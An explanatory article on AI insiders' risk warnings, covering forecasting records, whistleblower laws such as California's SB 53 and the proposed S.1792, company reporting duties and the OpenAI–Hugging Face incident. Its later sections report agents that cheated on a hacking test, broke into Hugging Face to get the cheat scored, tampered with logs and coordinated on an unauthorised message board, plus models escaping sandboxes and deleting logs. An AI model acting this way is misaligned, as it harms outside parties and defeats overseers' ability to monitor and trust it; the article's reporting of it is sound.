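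The fear is also older than the companies. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that these concerns go back decades and that the claim that they are a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false". He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the historical case in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. One reader agreed that nobody had invented the risk for hype, but could not rule out that companies were using it that way.

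That weaker version of the objection is hard to dismiss. An executive can sincerely believe in several dangers and choose to talk about the one that makes the technology sound most impressive. But if a company would warn of danger whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. People have to examine the technology, not the executives' motives, to find out whether it is dangerous, as *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues.

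The objection that these warnings are marketing is strongest when a company calls its unreleased model frighteningly capable and publishes no tests. It is weak when the warning comes from people who gave up shares to leave, or from scientists such as Yoshua Bengio who don't work for these companies.

### Whether staff play the danger down

Staff also have reasons to understate the risk. They own shares, they like their colleagues, and most people don't want to think that their work could kill anyone. Coxon says executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Bengio has said that he dismissed warnings for years because he loved the work.

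The most profitable belief for someone with shares in an AI company is that AI will be enormously powerful and that their own company can control it. Outsiders therefore have more reason to doubt such a person's claim that the next model will be astonishing than their claim that nobody knows how to control it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence went against his financial interest, since investors are unlikely to welcome it.

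People at safety nonprofits have the opposite incentive, because their donors give money when the danger seems real. Hindustan Times reports that some groups that amplified Coxon have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has long worried about AI. Critics see his exit as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation. Nobody has measured the size of these biases, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

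### How good the forecasts have been

Past predictions are a way to check insiders' judgment without guessing at their motives. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

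AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

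An earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, supports the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results, including a gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

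Other evidence gives less support to people who expected fast progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the actual top score was 40.7%. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, which it did not. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. He relies on figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

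Anthropic made an unusually clear prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for scepticism. The deadline has not quite passed.

These records give some evidence of how well executives and published experts forecast, but almost none for ordinary staff, because nobody has collected and scored staff forecasts. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On one question the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. He found the same overconfidence in people who expected rapid progress and in people who didn't.

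### From capabilities to catastrophe

Even an excellent record of predicting AI capabilities would not show that someone is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

This makes sense because a catastrophe would require not only capable models but also that the models have harmful aims and that safeguards fail. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 90% chance of extremely capable AI. One gives each of the other two conditions a 50% chance, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. The other gives each of them 5%, so the risk is about 0.2%. Their estimates differ a hundredfold, but benchmark scores test only the capability forecast, on which they agree.

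Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, made a mistake of this kind in 2016. He knew much less about hospitals than about neural networks, and he predicted that radiology would stop being a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than people. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length from a clip in which he gives two reasons he was wrong. He says that hospitals did more scans as scans became cheaper, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. Regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, and there are still plenty of radiologists.

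Townhall, a conservative site, takes this as a reason not to regulate AI. That goes too far, because experts who misjudge a technology's effects can also underestimate its harm. Hanania makes the argument more carefully in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected AI to transform daily life by now, but it has less force against Coxon, who fears what a future system might do and says that today's systems pose no risk of extinction.

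Catastrophe forecasts are also very hard to test. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is roughly 1% a year. Humanity therefore has a 99% chance of surviving the next year if he is right, and a 100% chance if Huang is right. Another year of survival would be only very weak evidence for Huang, since it is just 1.01 times as likely on his view. The 10% is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Axios explains that people inside a lab can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, although few people would board a plane if they were given the same estimate of the risk.

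Insiders could build a more relevant track record by predicting smaller events that bear on the danger. Before a model finishes training, a researcher could write down how often it will try to leave its sandbox and how often the monitors will notice. Outsiders could check such a prediction against a published figure like Anthropic's rate of 1.5% for Opus 5.5. After a few models, they could see whether staff who expect to lose control of AI anticipate trouble better than colleagues who don't.

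## Which laws protect AI staff who report danger

No general law in the United States stops a private company from dismissing someone who warns the government about a danger. Most whistleblower statutes that cover companies protect reports that the employer has broken a particular rule, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union protect some warnings about danger. A federal AI whistleblower bill has been before Congress since May 2025 but has not passed.

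### Why US law leaves a gap

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, with separate statutes for railway workers and food workers, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. AI staff have no federal statute of their own. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous could use Sarbanes-Oxley only by arguing that the company had misled investors about the danger.

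Even a whistleblower law written for the right industry can fail to protect employees because of a detail in its wording. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley were dismissed because the law was read narrowly. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law to cover these employees in 2010, eight years after passing it.

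Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. But if a company releases a model after tests show it can give excellent help to someone making a biological weapon, a tester who tells the government has no protection under the section unless the release broke a law.

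When no whistleblower statute applies, courts sometimes protect employees by ruling that a dismissal violated a clear public policy. An employee can't rely on this, because the outcome depends on the state, the judge and the facts, and even a good lawyer may struggle to predict it.

### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) narrowed the gap in September 2025. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An engineer who tests whether models can escape would almost certainly be covered, but a pretraining researcher, as Jacob Coxon was, might not be.

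A covered employee can report two things. One is a breach of SB 53's own rules for developers. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

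- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI gives the example of a model that is extremely good at explaining how to build conventional bombs for terrorist attacks, which would not qualify. LawAI was discussing an early draft, but the final list of weapons also omits conventional explosives. A model that could cause thousands of deaths slowly, through many separate incidents, would not qualify either.

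SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Staff at these companies can report catastrophic risks from any of their employer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, outside evaluators and the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send that office their own risk summaries. The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor or another agency, but the public can't obtain the report through a records request.

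Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either display a notice at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and check that it was received. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

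Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employee with a sincere but poorly founded worry could therefore be entitled to use the channel but not be protected afterwards.

### Proving retaliation under SB 53

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

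This second standard makes a big difference in close cases. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that its claim be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence has to make the claim highly probable, so the company would lose under that standard.

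Tomek Korbak was among the staff OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. To use SB 53, he would have to show that he was a covered employee, that his warnings about monitoring met the danger test or reported a breach, and that they contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to give the court the specifics it has withheld from the public. His conversations with METR would be a weaker basis for a claim because METR is not one of the listed recipients.

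Under SB 53, if the company loses, a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees. The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. Before issuing that order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues out of using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The law sets no fixed compensation for retaliation, but employees can add claims under other California laws.

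It is too early to tell whether staff use these protections. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

### How SB 53 changed before it passed

Late amendments to SB 53, often criticized for narrowing the law, reduced who it protects but expanded what they can report. The draft that LawAI examined covered employees and contractors at frontier companies, while the final version covers only employees with risk-related jobs. However, the draft required a reported risk to threaten more than 100 people, and the final version lowered that threshold to 50. The draft also protected reports of false or misleading statements about critical risks, while the final version protects reports of any breach of SB 53's rules for developers.

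The narrowing does little harm to someone who reports a breach of the law. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place for employees it doesn't cover, and it requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A product engineer who learns that the company skipped a test it had promised to run can report that as a legal violation under section 1102.5. The narrowing does harm an engineer who wants to report a serious danger that breaks no law.

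LawAI thought legislators had written even the early draft to avoid controversy rather than to give the strongest protection. There were reasons for caution. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and AI companies worry that a broad law would help staff take trade secrets to rivals. Staff whose job is to assess risk are also more likely to understand the evidence. But a company can decide who has that job, and someone outside the safety team may be the first to see a problem.

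In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits SB 53 for its secure channel, protection of internal reports and workplace notices. The notices may matter more than they seem to, because AIWI found that many insiders did not know or understand their company's procedures.

### Substantial and specific danger

Some laws protect people who warn of a danger even if it breaks no law and falls short of a catastrophe. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* concerned a police chief who had told a newspaper that her force was understaffed. In that case, a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the potential harm was.

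These factors would favour insiders who report a test result over those who report a forecast. An employee who warns that the sandbox for next week's test has a hole, and that the model got through it in three trials, identifies a particular danger and when it will arise. A warning that superintelligence could kill everyone within ten years describes a much worse harm, but a court would probably find it too general.

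New York's general whistleblower law uses the same phrase for private employers and covers former employees and many contractors. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions apply when, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes that their supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it.

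Whistleblower protection in Illinois and New York extends beyond reports of legal violations, although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the only such state. The Illinois statute, as quoted by LawAI, protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An AI engineer in Chicago may therefore have broader protection than one in San Francisco, where far more AI engineers work.

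### The European Union since August 2026

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, this took effect on 2 August 2026. The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff, trainees, shareholders and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also report directly to an authority.

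Employees face a lighter burden of proof than in California. They must show that they made a report and then suffered some harm at work, but they don't have to prove that the report led to the harm. The employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons for treating them that way.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened its online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with the officials handling their report. Until August 2026, the Directive could protect someone who reported a breach of the AI Act through the tool only if the same conduct also broke an EU law that the Directive already covered, such as one on product safety. Reports to the AI Office can now qualify for the Directive's protection without that second breach.

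The Directive still protects staff only if they report a breach of law or reasonably suspect that one is very likely. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the Act, so staff can often report the danger as a breach.

Staff who test unreleased models may have weaker protection, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission considers that the duties for the most capable models apply from training onwards, but a company could argue that its internal tests are exempt. Protection also depends on where staff work. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but would have great difficulty using European employment law against an employer in California.

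### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The most important federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792. Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would apply to employers in general, so it would cover a hospital or a bank that uses AI as well as a frontier developer. Workers, including contractors and former staff, could report:

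- a breach of federal law related to AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI

The last item would cover warnings like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak security against foreign states.

Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. They would need only a reasonable belief, so they would still be protected if they made an honest and sensible mistake.

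A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial. S.1792 takes its burden of proof from a law protecting airline staff, which uses the same two steps as California's. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a 2024 Sarbanes-Oxley case, that employees don't have to prove under this test that the employer intended to retaliate.

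A worker who won their case would get their job back, twice their back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights or take a dispute to private arbitration first.

### Gaps in the bill

Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that S.1792 was the strongest proposal so far but still had significant gaps. They and Mark Gitau had detailed their criticisms a month earlier. Two of the writers, Ganz and Koch, work on AI risk and whistleblower support, so they want broad protection, but most of the criticisms are based on the bill's wording.

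Gitau and colleagues would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law uses them, and courts might take years to settle what they mean. An employer could call almost any response appropriate, however superficial. Gitau and colleagues also say that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. That probably overstates the problem, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that both exist. But the wording is a problem for someone who has just found a danger, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

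The bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, which contains most AI rules. An employee who reported that a company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections unless they could also show that the company had broken federal law or mishandled a danger.

Double back pay may come to less than twice an employee's total pay, because a court might not count equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted equity, double back pay for one year out of work would be about $1.1 million. Without equity, it would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000. Courts have disagreed about whether back pay includes equity that an employee has not yet earned, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include it explicitly.

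Staff on work visas might have to leave the country before their case could go to court, since an H-1B holder generally has 60 days after losing a job and the court route would not open until day 180. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work for up to two years while a complaint is pending. They would also let courts order temporary protection, as California does.

They propose making retaliation more expensive with fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also presume retaliation if an employer acted against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could show otherwise. California's general whistleblower law already has such a presumption. The presumption would help honest staff whose managers left no written evidence, although an employee who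 expected to be fired for poor work could file a report to gain some protection.

### Where the federal proposals stand

No federal AI whistleblower law was in force at the start of December 2026. In late September, Senator Grassley tried to pass S.1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). 22 groups had signed a letter backing it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so a lack of organised support is not the obstacle.

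In June, Grassley and Chris Coons had also submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so this gave the proposal a better chance of becoming law. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although S.1792 had covered them from the start.

The defence bill was late. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Bills lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and half of the whistleblower bill's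 original sponsors are Democrats, so a new version would probably have a reasonable chance of passing.

The other proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June. Section 113 would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, including any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, even if nobody gets hurt.

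The draft might not benefit staff in California overall. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a court might have to decide whether its employment protections survived. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Transformer reported in December that the revised bill, which had not passed either, would not override stronger state laws.

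### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer on a safety team finds that the closed environment for next week's hacking test has an unfiltered network connection. In trials, a model got through it three times. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing. The engineer then tells a government body that the relevant law recognises. Nobody has been harmed. The case resembles the one Sayidali and colleagues use, in which an employee foresees the Hugging Face break-in. For each law in the table, the engineer is assumed to work where that law applies.

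| Law | Does it protect the engineer? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law today | Probably not | Whether the warning also reports a breach covered by an existing statute, such as fraud on investors |
| California's section 1102.5 | Sometimes | Whether the engineer reasonably suspects a breach of law, such as the company ignoring its own safety framework |
| California's SB 53 | Probably | Whether an escape could plausibly harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
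| New York's general law | Probably | Whether the danger is substantial and specific; the engineer has already tried the employer |
| Illinois's general law | Probably | Whether the engineer believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably, if the AI Act covers the test | Whether the company is breaking its duty to reduce systemic risks, and whether the exemption for testing applies |
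| S.1792, if passed | Probably | Whether doing nothing was a failure to respond appropriately |
| Great American AI Act, if passed | Possibly | The final wording of the whistleblower section; the June draft counts failed safeguards as critical incidents |

The engineer would have a weaker case under S.1792 if the company punished the engineer for the first conversation with the manager, before it had failed to respond to a warning. The engineer might avoid this problem by pointing out that a thief could use the same connection to steal the model, because the bill protects reports of security lapses regardless of how the company responded.

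SB 53 gives staff who want protection a reason to emphasise the worst plausible outcome, which could make their warnings less accurate. The Hugging Face break-in does not appear to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who had predicted exactly what happened might have been describing a risk below California's threshold. An engineer who had predicted a far worse attack, with reasonable cause, would have been protected.

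### Trade secrets

A law that protects an employee from dismissal may not protect them from a lawsuit over trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity doesn't cover an employee who reveals a secret to explain a danger that breaks no law.

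S.1792 might not solve the problem, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that it is unlawful to reveal its secrets about a danger that breaks no law. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but few engineers would want to be the test case. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

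Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods secret. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could obtain a rival's methods by hiring away its staff. It suggests designating a government office to receive reports about AI, which could store sensitive material securely and would give staff an obvious place to go.

Confidentiality agreements can deter reports even when no court would enforce them. SB 53 forbids agreements that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. S.1792 would make such agreements unenforceable against a protected report. Gitau and colleagues propose going further and banning employers from imposing them at all, as the SEC does for reports about securities.

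### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53's special protections don't cover contractors, even though some of them test models. S.1792 would cover contractors but leave out many outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work. For example, METR may examine a developer's models under an agreement without the developer paying anything, so the developer wouldn't count as the employer of METR's researchers.

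Such a researcher might see that the developer had published only its favourable test results. The developer can't dismiss the researcher, but it could end METR's access. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect any person or organisation with access to a non-public model under a written agreement. There are precedents. Federal law protects employees of government contractors, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that Sarbanes-Oxley covers staff of a listed company's contractors.

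Protecting evaluation organisations from retaliation might lead developers to let fewer evaluators in. A developer may have ordinary reasons to change evaluators, but any change after a critical report could lead to a lawsuit. The proposal would work better if the law also required developers to give evaluators access.

### Telling the public

Staff who go to the press have much less protection. SB 53 does not list journalists as recipients, and S.1792 does not mention public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but would never protect the disclosure of classified information.

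They go too far in calling protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, because government employees already have some. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain overnight flights during a hijacking alert. After members of Congress objected, the government dropped the plan within a day, and it later fired MacLean. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015. Connecticut also lets private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speech on matters of public concern, unless the speech substantially interfered with their work.

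The EU Directive protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or would expose them to retaliation. The two OpenAI employees who told The New York Times about poor monitoring had warned executives, but there is no public sign that they had gone to an authority. Under the European rules, they would probably have needed one of these exceptions. Gitau and colleagues propose a looser test, under which a failed internal report could be enough.

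### Paying whistleblowers

The laws and bills on AI described here offer whistleblowers no rewards, but the SEC has offered them since Congress changed the law in 2010. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million.

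Some evidence suggests that the programme deters fraud as well as uncovering it. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies whose staff had just become eligible for rewards with companies whose staff could already claim them under state laws. They estimated that the programme made accounting fraud about 12 to 22% less likely. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

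Under the False Claims Act, the government also pays people who expose fraud against it. It has recovered about $85 billion under the law since 1986, according to *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. That total doesn't show how much the government would have recovered without paying whistleblowers. An employee of an AI company might be able to use this law if the company lied about a model's safety to win a government contract.

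Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. An AI office with a small technical staff would struggle to find the serious warnings among so many tips.

The SEC's model would also be a poor fit for AI dangers, because it pays whistleblowers a share of a penalty. If an engineer's warning prevents an accident and the company has broken no law, there is no penalty to share. Even a breach of SB 53 carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, and the SEC's rules allow rewards only when penalties exceed that amount. Even if it qualified, a 30% share would be $300,000, compared with the $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Legislators could instead offer a fixed sum for a report that leads a company to fix a serious danger, but someone would have to judge, after the fix, how serious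 the danger had been.

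## Company reports, outside evaluators and inspections

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to tell the state about serious safety incidents and about the risks of models they use only internally. Outside evaluators have begun working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some information can now get out without an employee risking their job, although the companies still control much of what outsiders see.

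### What California makes companies report

SB 53, the state law that also protects some whistleblowers, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million four main reporting duties.

| What the company must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed every year, with important changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| A report on each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played | By the time the company releases the model | Anyone |
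| A summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report on each critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same office; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |

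The company writes all four documents. Before publishing the first two, it can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. It must describe, as far as it can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the documents. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a seriously misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but would first have to find out about the violation.

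Incident reports and internal risk summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized account of the incidents each year.

The 4 test runs in which the engineer's model deleted its logs might not appear in any of these documents. SB 53 counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company might mention the runs in its public report if it released the model. If it kept the model for internal use, it might include a line about them in its quarterly summary to the state, or leave them out.

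*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting for proof could expose people to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

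After a year, companies have made more progress on their part of this arrangement than the government has on its part. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still needs more people who can evaluate models and a way to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also hasn't worked out how to address AI that automates AI research. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first. The level of detail matters a great deal because a vague commitment, such as a promise to "test appropriately", is hard to enforce.

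Few people are qualified to do the checking, and they move between research, government and AI companies. One writer of the Carnegie study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of how a developer discloses an incident it caused. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it without knowing who was responsible. About ten days after the 11 July intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

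In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described a security incident during a model evaluation, said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and promised a technical report within weeks. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it validate its understanding of what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour.

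SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. A break-in at another company is not by itself a critical safety incident under the law, unless it causes death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The clause on deception might apply, since the models got round OpenAI's controls during a test of their hacking ability that was not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that the incident did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Any report it filed would have gone to the state, and neither Hugging Face nor the public would have had a right to see it.

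Three outsiders investigated on OpenAI's premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood. They spent six days there in total and took no payment from OpenAI, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes. OpenAI had the right to redact their report, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

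OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company had never intended to release this model, so testing public models would not have warned Hugging Face about it.

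In an outside report, investigators counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

It also clarified what the agents were trying to do. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that they were taking a test of hacking skill and found a way to cheat on it within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This motive is less sinister than attacking a company for its own sake, but it is not reassuring that models would go so far to pass a test.

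The investigators called their work brief. Even if all three had spent six full days on site doing nothing but reading, each would have had to read about 3,900 messages and files a day. They must have relied heavily on sampling and software, so they could have missed a rare but important exchange.

OpenAI also influenced the investigation's scope. The report covers 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt says that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July. The agents' attack on RubyGems in May fell outside both periods, and the public did not yet know about it. A reader of the August report could therefore have learned a lot about one incident without knowing that there were others.

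### METR's assessment of Anthropic

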